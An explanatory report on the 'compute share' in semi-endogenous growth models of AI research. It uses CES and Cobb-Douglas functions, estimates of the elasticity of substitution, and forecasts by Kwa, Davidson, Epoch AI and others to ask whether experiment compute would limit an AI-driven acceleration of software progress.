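# The compute share in growth models of AI research, and whether it rises toward one

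## What the compute share is and where it enters the models

Growth models of AI research assume that a laboratory produces progress in AI software from two inputs, computing power for experiments ("experiment compute") and cognitive labour. The laboratory uses experiment compute to test new architectures, training methods and data. Cognitive labour is the work, by people or AI systems, of choosing what to test, writing the code and interpreting the results. The compute share is the percentage rise in research effort that comes from one percent more experiment compute, with cognitive labour unchanged.

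Cognitive labour and compute may soon grow at very different speeds. AI systems already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so the supply of cognitive labour could expand within months as the systems improve, while chip factories take years to build. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) counts the need for experiment compute among the frictions that could slow an AI-driven speed-up of software progress. The strength of this friction depends on the compute share. Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the cognitive labour and no new chips, and the share stays constant. With a share of 0.3, research effort rises about fivefold. With a share of 0.9, it rises by about a quarter. With a share of one, the extra labour adds nothing, and software progress depends entirely on the supply of hardware. It is contested whether the share would stay constant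 as labour grew.

### The law of motion

The core of these models comes from macroeconomics. Around 1990 several theories of growth implied that an economy with more researchers would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and proposed a modified law for the production of ideas. In the notation now common in work on AI, the law is

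dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the units. For AI, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its original prediction task fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A rose about 700-fold by that measure.

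The exponent λ captures duplicated effort. Ten teams working at the same time will run some of the same experiments, so doubling the effort R usually less than doubles the pace of discovery. Doubling R raises the pace by 41 percent when λ is 0.5, and doubles it when λ is one, because then there is no duplication.

The meaning of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

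(dA/dt)/A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find because the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as A rises. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. A laboratory can make each of these discoveries only once. When β is between zero and one, a larger stock of ideas still speeds up discovery in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage rate constant.

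Consider a laboratory whose research effort never changes, with β equal to one. A then rises by the same absolute amount every year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two and the third takes four. Progress never stops, but its growth rate sinks toward zero. To keep the growth rate steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that effort must itself grow exponentially. Writing g for a growth rate, the condition is

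g_A = (λ/β) · g_R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, meaning the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Economists call these models semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on how fast the inputs grow, which is set outside the model. Inputs grow through population growth in Jones's economy and through hiring and chip purchases in an AI laboratory.

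The return to research varies widely between fields. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density grew at a stable 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start. This implies a β of about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the American economy as a whole. If λ is one, the return is therefore about five for chips and about a third for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a return of roughly one for AI software, and the central estimates that Tadepalli collects from other work lie between 0.8 and 4.

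The steady-growth formula is exact only in the long run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that this hardly matters for AI, because the inputs have grown so fast that the system closes half of any gap to its steady path within months. The formula is a less reliable approximation if AI systems abruptly change the pace of research.

### Research effort and the share

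So far R has been a single number. To ask about compute, one has to open it up:

R = F(E, N)

E is experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on trying things out, as distinct from the final training run of a model the laboratory releases. N is cognitive labour, counted in equivalents of human researchers. The compute share, written s, is the elasticity of R with respect to E:

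s = (∂R/∂E) · (E/R)

The compute share s is an elasticity, so if s is 0.4, one percent more experiment compute gives 0.4 percent more research effort. Under the law of motion, this raises the pace of discovery by λ times 0.4 percent.

Modellers usually assume that F has constant returns to scale, so that doubling both inputs doubles R. Nothing is lost by this. R has no natural unit, and any tendency for a laboratory twice the size to be less than twice as productive can go into λ. Under constant returns the elasticities with respect to the two inputs add up to one, labour's elasticity is 1 − s, and the growth of effort is a weighted average:

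g_R = s · g_E + (1 − s) · g_N

Substituting this into the steady-growth condition shows that software progress equals the return to research multiplied by a weighted average of compute growth and labour growth, where s is the weight on compute growth.

Combining people, AI systems and experiments into one index R assumes that they all interact with the existing stock of ideas in the same way. This assumption lets researchers use data on human laboratories to predict automated ones, which is why Cunningham and colleagues make it, though they admit that nobody has a good idea what the function combining these inputs looks like. Treating researchers as interchangeable units when counting N is also open to objection, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli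 finds this implausible and replaces the single count with a list of tasks, some of which AI cannot yet do at all.

How s behaves depends on how readily labour can replace compute, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose the price of compute falls by 10 percent relative to the price of research labour. A cost-minimising laboratory will use more compute per researcher, and σ is the percentage rise in that ratio for each one percent fall in the relative price. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises by about 5 percent, less than the fall in price, so compute's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by about 20 percent and the share rises. If σ is 1, the two changes cancel and the share stays the same. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

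The usual way to build this into a model is the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a · E^ρ + (1 − a) · N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between zero and one. A σ of 0.5 gives a ρ of −1, and a σ of 2 gives a ρ of 0.5. As σ approaches zero, the function approaches fixed proportions, where an extra researcher without extra compute adds nothing. The inputs become interchangeable as σ grows without limit. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) use the same form for capital and labour in the whole economy, and they interpret the evidence as putting σ at or below one.

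When σ is one, ρ is zero and the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = E^s · N^(1−s). The share s is then a constant exponent, however much compute or labour the laboratory has. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits this kind of function to five decades of AI research and finds an exponent of 0.2 for computing resources and 0.8 for labour. In a variant of their model, Whitfill and colleagues use a labour exponent of about 0.67 for OpenAI, which leaves about 0.33 for compute. The two compute figures measure different things, since the 0.2 describes a whole field over decades and the 0.33 describes a single company that buys chips on a vast scale. For any σ other than one, s changes with the ratio of labour to compute, so a single estimate gives the share only at one moment.

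Past growth is a poor guide to the share because both inputs have grown quickly at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. The growth rate of R is a weighted average of these two rates, so when they are equal it is the same whatever the weights. They can therefore conclude that R tripled without knowing s, but they cannot infer s from that growth. The share matters when staff grows more slowly than compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite growth in OpenAI's staff of 1.6 times a year. If compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple annually while labour grows 1.6 times, a share of one implies a return to research of 1.0, and a share of 0.33 implies about 1.6. An analyst who gets the share wrong will then misjudge how productive research has been.

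### Why a laboratory's budget can reveal the share

Nobody can observe an elasticity directly. What a laboratory spends is at least observable in principle, and under some conditions the two coincide.

Suppose a laboratory wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost and pays a price p_E for each unit of compute and p_N for each unit of labour. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar must buy the same amount of research whichever input it goes to; otherwise the laboratory could save money by shifting it. Each price is therefore proportional to what the input adds, with a common factor μ, the cost of one more unit of research:

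p_E = μ · ∂R/∂E and p_N = μ · ∂R/∂N

Multiply the first equation by E, the second by N, and add them. The left-hand side becomes total spending. On the right, constant returns to scale imply that E · ∂R/∂E + N · ∂R/∂N equals R (a result known to mathematicians as Euler's theorem), so total spending is μR. Dividing the compute bill by the total gives

p_E · E / (p_E · E + p_N · N) = (∂R/∂E) · (E/R) = s

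The left-hand side is the cost share of experiment compute, and the right-hand side is the compute share.

Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million a year on experiment compute and $40 million on researchers, and s is 0.6. Moving $1 million from salaries to chips raises compute by 1.67 percent, which adds 1 percent to research effort. It also cuts labour by 2.5 percent, which, at an elasticity of 0.4, reduces research effort by 1 percent. The laboratory therefore gains nothing by moving money in either direction. If s is 0.7 instead, the labour elasticity is 0.3, and the same transfer adds about 1.17 percent and subtracts 0.75 percent. The laboratory should then keep moving money to chips until another dollar would add the same research effort whether spent on chips or researchers.

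The derivation assumes that the laboratory minimises costs and can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a laboratory does not minimise costs, its spending still reflects what its managers believe each input is worth, which is informative but weaker evidence. If a laboratory wants more chips at the market price but cannot get them, its cost share will be below its true s, because each chip it has is worth more to its research than it paid. Even a perfectly measured budget describes only the present mix of inputs, so it cannot by itself show what s would be with a hundred times the labour.

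### Quantities that share the name

AI systems that do research run on chips, just as experiments do. A laboratory that uses them pays for experiment compute (E), research inference compute (I, the computing power that runs the AI researchers) and human staff. The AI researchers and the staff together supply N. "The compute share" can then mean any of several things, which causes a good deal of confusion.

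Throughout, s is the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute, with cognitive labour fixed. It differs from two other quantities. One is the fraction of all research spending that buys compute of any kind, including the compute that runs AI researchers. The other is the split of research compute between experiments and AI researchers, which leaves out salaries. Two hypothetical laboratories show how much the three can differ. Each spends $100 million on research, not counting the final training run, and minimises its costs.

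| | Partly automated laboratory | Fully automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | $50 million | $50 million |
| Compute for AI researchers | $20 million | $50 million |
| Human staff | $30 million | none |
| Compute share, s | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compute of any kind in research spending | 70% | 100% |
| Experiments in research compute | 71% | 50% |

In the fully automated laboratory, all research spending goes to compute, but s is still one half, and more or better AI researchers would still speed up the work. So even if compute soon accounts for nearly all research costs, that would not settle whether s rises toward one. Published figures can be misread in the same way. Some estimates report the fraction of a company's computing power that goes to experiments rather than final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this is not the fraction of research spending that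 goes to experiments, because it leaves out salaries.

The meaning of "compute" also needs checking in theoretical work. Tadepalli uses it only for the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and states that his model therefore does not cover bottlenecks in experiments. He measures growth in research inputs by growth in staff, about 2.4 times a year, which in this report's terms amounts to setting s to zero. His elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers concerns AI labour replacing human labour, so it is not evidence on whether either can replace experiments.

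### How compute came into the models

Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to two works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (the Jones of the law of motion) asked what happens to growth when machines take over tasks in production and in the search for ideas. In their framework the tasks are complements, so as machines make some of them cheap, the ones that still need people account for a growing share of the cost and come to limit overall progress. Economists name this effect after William Baumol. The three stressed full automation as the condition for explosive growth because a few slow but essential tasks are enough to prevent it.

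Their scarce input was human labour. The worry about the compute share is based on the same logic, but with experiments as the scarce input that will not speed up.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, was an early formal model of how AI progress might accelerate once AI contributes to its own development. Tadepalli lists it among the calibrated models that set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how capital replaces labour in the aggregate economy, which are fairly indirect evidence of what happens inside an AI laboratory.

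Later models treat experiment compute in different ways. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues makes it the only input to algorithmic progress, which fixes s at one. They say that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software-only take-off from the start. A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. They use the model to forecast an AI system's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. When they add human labour with an exponent of 0.67, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent, both because compute also raises capability directly through larger training runs and because staff numbers grow slowly. A share of one and a share of one third therefore lead to nearly the same forecast as long as labour grows slowly,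 but the forecasts diverge when AI makes labour grow fast.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) put a CES function of compute and labour inside the Jones law and estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from data. The compute share s can then change over time, and its path depends on σ.

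## Why complementarity would push the share toward one

Those who expect compute to limit AI research think that a large influx of AI researchers would quickly exhaust a laboratory's capacity to run experiments on its chips. After that, another researcher would add almost nothing and another chip would add a great deal, so the compute share would rise. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that this argument depends on labour and compute being complements, which means that σ is below one.

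### The share when labour outgrows compute

Differentiating the CES function with respect to E gives the research effort that one more unit of compute adds:

∂R/∂E = a · E^(ρ−1) · R^(1−ρ)

Multiplying by E/R turns this into the compute share, s = a · (E/R)^ρ. The same steps for labour give 1 − s = (1 − a) · (N/R)^ρ. Dividing one by the other removes R:

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] · (E/N)^ρ

The left-hand side is the share written as odds, so a share of two thirds means odds of two to one. The weight a is constant, so the odds depend only on the ratio of compute to labour. If labour grows a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, the odds change by a factor of 100^(−ρ). When ρ is negative, the odds rise without limit as labour grows, and s tends to one. When ρ is zero, the ratio has no effect and s stays constant. When ρ is positive, s falls toward zero.

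Suppose the number of researchers per chip doubles. Compute is then half as plentiful relative to labour, which lowers its share, but each chip is worth more relative to a researcher, which raises it. If σ is 0.5, the relative value of a chip quadruples, which more than offsets the halving, and the ratio of compute's share to labour's doubles. If σ is 2, the relative value rises by only 41 percent, so the ratio falls by 29 percent.

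The table starts from a share of two thirds and holds experiment compute constant.

| Cognitive labour | σ = 0.5 (ρ = −1) | σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | σ = 2 (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 times | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| 100 times | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 times | 0.9995 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

The further σ is below one, the sooner the share gets close to one. With σ at 0.5, the share reaches 0.99 once labour has grown about 50-fold. With σ at about 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), the same share requires a 300-million-fold increase. People who agree that labour and compute are complements can therefore still disagree about whether compute will account for nearly all of research within any period that matters.

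The formula also implies, awkwardly for anyone who believes in strong complementarity, that compute's share may have been falling until recently. The share rises only if labour grows faster than compute, and compute may have been growing faster. Suppose experiment compute tripled every year while staff grew at OpenAI's rate of 1.6 times a year. With σ at 0.5, a share of 0.9 would have dropped to about 0.58 within three years, and it would turn upward only once AI made cognitive labour grow faster than the supply of chips. If staff also tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the share would have stayed at 0.9.

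### The ceiling on research effort

When ρ is negative, there is a limit to what labour can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. The term N^ρ shrinks to zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches a^(1/ρ) · E. The weight a has no direct meaning, but the share at the start, s₀, equals a · (E/R₀)^ρ, where R₀ is research effort at the start. Substituting for a gives

R_max / R₀ = s₀^(1/ρ)

If compute's share starts at two thirds, unlimited labour multiplies research effort by 1.5 when ρ is −1 and by about 7.6 when ρ is −0.2. If σ is one or higher, adding labour can increase research effort without limit.

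A laboratory with strong complementarity gets close to its ceiling after a modest increase in labour. With ρ at −1, ten times the labour raises effort 1.43 times, and any further increase in labour adds less than 5 percent. With ρ at −0.2, effort rises 1.9 times with ten times the labour and 4.2 times with a thousand times the labour, still far below the ceiling of 7.6. Under Cobb-Douglas, the same increases in labour raise effort 2.2 times and 10 times. Mild complementarity is therefore hard to distinguish from none when labour has grown only tenfold, but the difference is large once labour has grown a thousandfold.

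The ceiling applies to research effort, and the pace of discovery rises by less if λ is below one. With λ at 0.5, a 7.6-fold increase in effort makes discovery about 2.8 times as fast. Software keeps improving after effort reaches its ceiling, but ever more slowly if ideas get harder to find. People in the debate say that such an acceleration "fizzles".

The ceiling depends on the starting share at least as much as on σ. Each entry in the next table is the ceiling on research effort with unlimited labour, as a multiple of initial research effort.

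| Compute share at the start | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 43 | 3,125 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 13 | 243 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

If compute starts with a small share, most of the gain from increasing inputs comes from labour, which can grow a great deal before experiments limit progress. All the starting values in the table are plausible. The earlier Cobb-Douglas figures were 0.2 for the whole field and about a third for OpenAI, and Tom Davidson assumes one half in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports at second hand that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. With a starting share of one half, these give ceilings between about 2 and 100. With a share of 0.2, the highest ceiling would be above 45,000. Anyone who takes σ from another industry and guesses the starting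 share can therefore get almost any ceiling, unless σ is well below 0.7.

### The argument from experiments

The main reason to expect a σ below one is that machine learning is empirical. A researcher may have good reason to think a new training method will work, but finding out requires training a model with it, which takes compute. Careful planning reduces the compute needed, and abundant AI researchers could plan very carefully. But according to a sceptical argument that Forethought sets out and then replies to, better planning eventually stops reducing it further. After that, because ideas get harder to find, progress slows unless the number of chips grows. The problem is worse if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

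Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, came to this argument after working with a simpler model. That model, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, treats cognitive labour as the only input to research. Under this assumption, AI software could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips if the return to research is above one. For the chess program Stockfish, which has the best data, the estimated return is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimates for four other kinds of software are above one, but each relies on a single data point.

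The same post warns that the model overstates the case for acceleration if progress also requires experiments and better software does not make them much cheaper. The Stockfish figure is a reason to take this warning seriously, because Epoch measured research effort by the number of tests the program's developers ran on proposed changes. The 0.83 is therefore a return to ideas and tests together, and cannot show what more ideas would achieve without more tests.

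Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection central to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, which presents its writers' views and not necessarily Epoch's. They accept that if research needed only researchers, a "software-only singularity", meaning runaway improvement on a fixed stock of chips, would be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments. If data and thought are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, and continuing it requires more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only after spreading through the semiconductor supply chain and probably through much of the economy that supplies it.

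As part of their evidence, Erdil and Barnett note that, among the kinds of software they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. They take this as a sign that compute matters, but concede that it cannot show how strongly compute and researchers complement each other. A Cobb-Douglas laboratory with a large but constant compute share would produce the same pattern, so the pattern is evidence about how high s has been but little evidence about whether it would rise.

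They also point out that people have long been automating parts of research, with software libraries, laboratory equipment and, more recently, language models that write code. Science did not speed up dramatically as a result, which is consistent with research tasks being complements. But as they say, this evidence concerns how research tasks relate to each other, and only indirectly how researchers relate to experiments.

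Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate from outside AI research. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett write that with a value like this, a software-only singularity would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but they give no calculation. Davidson tried to reconstruct one with ρ at −0.4 and a starting compute share of one half, and found that progress could become at most about six times faster. His figure is a limit on speed, whereas the original claim concerns the total gain in efficiency. It is also sensitive to the starting share. With σ at 0.7 and a share of one third, research effort could rise to at most 13 times its initial level.

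Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, acknowledge that the evidence for this is weak. They know of no good estimate of σ for AI research and do not rule out a value of one or more. Without such an estimate, they would presume complementarity because economists have found it in many other parts of the economy, and they would treat a software-only singularity as unlikely until someone produces evidence that AI research is different.

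### Weak links

This presumption rests on a more general theory, which extends the framework of complementary tasks that Charles Jones had proposed with Aghion and Benjamin Jones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Tonetti describe an economy that produces output by combining many tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If machines could do all but one of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the economy's output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task. Jones and Tonetti call a task that limits output in this way a weak link.

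They calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive while the others stay as they are. The formula is the same as for the ceiling on research effort, with the cost share of the unimproved tasks in place of s₀. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at the cognitive tasks that now account for a third of GDP. The other tasks would have a starting share of two thirds, so GDP would rise by about a fifth if σ is 0.3 and by half if σ is 0.5. A laboratory with the same starting share and a σ of 0.5 would face the same 1.5-fold ceiling. Nearly all spending then goes to the unimproved tasks, which in AI research would be experiments.

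Jones and Tonetti test this against the history of computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above one, an input that became so abundant should have taken a growing share of income. Computers' share of American business income rose to 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The fall is what complementarity implies for an input that becomes plentiful. The evidence is only suggestive, since many other things changed in the American economy over those years. Compute was also the plentiful input in this case, while the argument about AI research requires labour to become plentiful and compute to stay scarce.

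Jones and Tonetti's accounts for American business as a whole give less support for a rising compute share. They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines and people had kept the same tasks they had in 1950, the share of income going to capital would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023. It rose instead, from 35 to 42 percent, because machines, the input that had become abundant, kept taking over tasks from people.

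In an automated laboratory, cognitive labour would be the abundant input, and its share would shrink toward zero if the same questions still required experiments. It might not shrink if researchers learned to answer some of those questions by reasoning instead of training a model, for example by predicting the result of a large run from theory. Jones and Tonetti note that once tasks can move between capital and labour, the elasticity between the two inputs is higher than the elasticity between tasks. The weak-links account therefore supports a compute share near one only to the extent that reasoning cannot replace experiments. Whether it can is a question about machine learning, which cannot be settled with data on national income.

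### Whether estimates from manufacturing apply to research

Erdil and Barnett cite a figure of 0.7 from a working paper. The published version, Oberfield and Raval (2021), appeared seven years later and gave a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing. The bottom of that range would make compute a much tighter constraint. The paper's method is stronger than most. Wages differ between American cities partly for reasons unrelated to factory technology, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Oberfield and Raval used these differences to estimate how much more plants rely on machinery when they face higher wages.

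The estimated elasticity within a plant was only 0.3 to 0.5. The figure for the whole sector is higher because, when wages rise, plants that use a lot of machinery can undercut plants that use a lot of labour and gain sales. This shift between plants accounts for about a third of all substitution in manufacturing. Something similar could happen inside an AI laboratory. Some projects, such as testing a new architecture at scale, need a great deal of compute for each researcher, while others, such as cleaning training data or making code run faster, probably need less. A laboratory with abundant labour could shift effort toward the labour-heavy projects. The σ that matters for the compute share would then be higher than the σ within any single project. How much higher depends on how useful the labour-heavy projects are, which can't be learned from manufacturing data.

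The elasticity also depends on the time horizon. The range of 0.5 to 0.7 describes firms choosing among existing technologies. When Oberfield and Raval let the available technologies change in response to prices, the elasticity lies somewhere between their baseline estimate and one. The two inputs are still complements, but the ceiling on research effort can be much higher. From a starting compute share of two thirds, the ceiling is 2.6 times the initial level of research effort with σ at 0.7, and 38 times with σ at 0.9. AI researchers continually develop new ways to do AI research, so the higher, longer-run elasticity may be the relevant one. Davidson bases one of his replies on this point.

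Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, studied research directly rather than relying on evidence from factories. They fitted a CES function to all American research and development between 1968 and 2019. They measured output by patent applications, labour by the number of people in scientific and technical occupations, and capital by the accumulated stock of past R&D investment. Their preferred estimates put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.7 to 0.8, significantly below one. They also found that labour, after adjusting for its rising productivity, had grown faster than capital. They think ideas seem to be getting harder to find largely because research equipment is scarce. Erdil and Barnett expect something similar for AI, with chips as the scarce input instead of laboratory equipment.

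It is the best support for the complementarity view outside AI, but it allows a wide range of outcomes. With σ between 0.7 and 0.8, the ceiling on research effort is between 2.6 and 5 if the share starts at two thirds, and between 13 and 81 if it starts at one third, the capital share that Growiec and colleagues assume in one of their two preferred versions.

The estimate is also less firm than the narrow range suggests. Oberfield and Raval cite a theorem by Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez that nobody can recover an elasticity of substitution from the history of inputs, outputs and marginal products alone. A researcher also has to assume something about how the productivity of each input changed over time. Growiec and colleagues tried several such assumptions and got elasticities from 0.74 to 2.5. Their preferred versions fit the data much better than the others, but those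 versions let the productivity of capital move in long waves. A reader who finds the waves implausible has less reason to believe the elasticity.

Their R&D capital also differs from experiment compute. It includes telescopes and particle colliders as well as computing facilities, and much of that equipment serves one narrow purpose. Chips are more flexible, because a laboratory can switch them to a different kind of experiment within hours. If that flexibility lets additional researchers find better uses for the same chips, σ could be higher in AI research than in American R&D as a whole.

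## Why others keep the share constant or expect a small rise

Even if labour and compute are complements, the compute share need not move much. The ratio of the compute share to the labour share depends on (E/N)^ρ, so it stays roughly constant if ρ is close to zero or if compute grows about as fast as labour. Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, keeps the share constant and relies mainly on the growth of compute. Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, accept that the share may rise but think ρ is close to zero.

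### Kwa's constant share

Kwa wanted to forecast when AI will do nearly all the work of AI research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, he reduces the AI Futures Project's model from 33 parameters to eight and combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function:

dA/dt = N^α · E^ζ · A^(1−β), with N = L/(1 − f)

L is the number of human researchers and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. Once AI can do half the tasks, people work only on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human labour and N is twice L. At 99 percent, N is 100 times L. The formula assumes that AI is always fast enough at the tasks it can do, and that extra work on one task cannot make up for missing work on another. As training compute grows and software improves, f approaches one along an S-shaped curve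 but never reaches it.

The sum of α and ζ corresponds to λ, and compute's fraction of that sum is the compute share. Kwa puts the sum between 0.8 and 1 and labour's fraction between 0.12 and 0.35, so the compute share is between 0.65 and 0.88. He calls these values educated guesses. His compute share is constant, but it is far above the shares of 0.2 and one third in the Cobb-Douglas models described earlier.

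Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, and that staff numbers double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10 percent a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, at first about doubling each year. The model's median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032, and by 2035 research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times today's level.

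Labour's exponent has little effect on that date, because both inputs grow quickly. In a rough calculation with Kwa's middle values, most of the growth in research output comes from compute. If AI reaches 99 percent automation at the start of 2034, effective labour will have grown about 800-fold by then and compute about 600-fold. With exponents of 0.21 for labour and 0.69 for compute, labour multiplies research output by about four and compute by about 80.

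### Does a constant share distort the forecast?

Kwa asked Eli Lifland, who helped build the AI Futures Model, why that model did not use Cobb-Douglas. Lifland replied that Cobb-Douglas implies infinitely fast progress if compute grows without limit while labour stays fixed. Kwa does not find this so implausible, since he thinks a laboratory with unlimited compute could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. However, the worry about the compute share is about unlimited labour rather than unlimited compute.

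His other, more relevant defence is that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period his model covers, too little to affect the results much. On paths that reach 99 percent automation around 2034, the ratio hardly changes. One can check this by using a CES function to calculate how the growth of labour relative to compute on different paths would change a share that starts at two thirds.

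| Path | Growth of labour relative to compute | Share if ρ = −0.2 | Share if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% automation at the start of 2034 | 1.3 times | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 99% automation at the start of 2030 | 14 times | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 100 times the labour, no new compute | 100 times | 0.83 | 0.995 |

The first two rows use Kwa's middle values for staff, compute and automation. On the slow path, the share barely moves even under strong complementarity, so Cobb-Douglas is a good approximation whatever σ is. On the fast path, Cobb-Douglas is a good approximation only if complementarity is weak. Kwa acknowledges that the ratio matters most for his fastest trajectories, in which people and AI systems each have much less compute than they do today.

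If compute is fixed and its share starts at two thirds, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research effort 4.6 times under Cobb-Douglas, about 3.1 times if ρ is −0.2 and 1.5 times if ρ is −1. Cobb-Douglas therefore overstates effort by half if complementarity is mild, and threefold if it is strong. The errors are somewhat smaller at the middle of Kwa's range, a share of about 0.77, where the three multiples are 3.0, 2.1 and 1.3. An error of half is tolerable in a forecast whose other inputs are guesses, but a threefold error is not.

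The AI Futures team objected to Kwa's defence in the discussion of his post. In their model the ratio changes by far more than 100-fold, because AI eventually automates coding completely. But they agreed that Cobb-Douglas seems reasonable for a model like Kwa's, in which full automation never happens.

This disagreement results from different automation curves. In Kwa's formula, effective labour always remains tied to the number of people because AI cannot do a few of the tasks. The AI Futures Project uses a curve that passes 100 percent because it expects AI to eventually be able to do every important coding task. From then on, labour can grow as fast as AI systems can multiply and improve. The next table shows the effect on research effort, again starting from a share of two thirds and with compute fixed.

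| Growth in labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 times | 22 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 million times | 100 | 18 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

At a millionfold increase, even a ρ of −0.1 reduces the gain to less than a fifth of what it would be under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa's defence therefore holds for his question of when AI will do 99 percent of the work, but not for what happens after that.

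### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa (2026) took an empirical approach. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa asked how much more research each person was getting done, which he calls "researcher uplift". An uplift of two means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast.

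Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has helped only with coding. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa then replaced Cobb-Douglas with a CES function and found that the answer hardly changed.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
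|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If the two kinds of work are strong complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it. To still produce eight times as much code, they must have become far faster at coding, and the time this frees for other work makes up for the weak substitution. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend almost all their time coding, so a modest speed-up can explain the eightfold rise. The estimate is this stable only because eight happens to be close to the number at which the two effects cancel, about 7.4.

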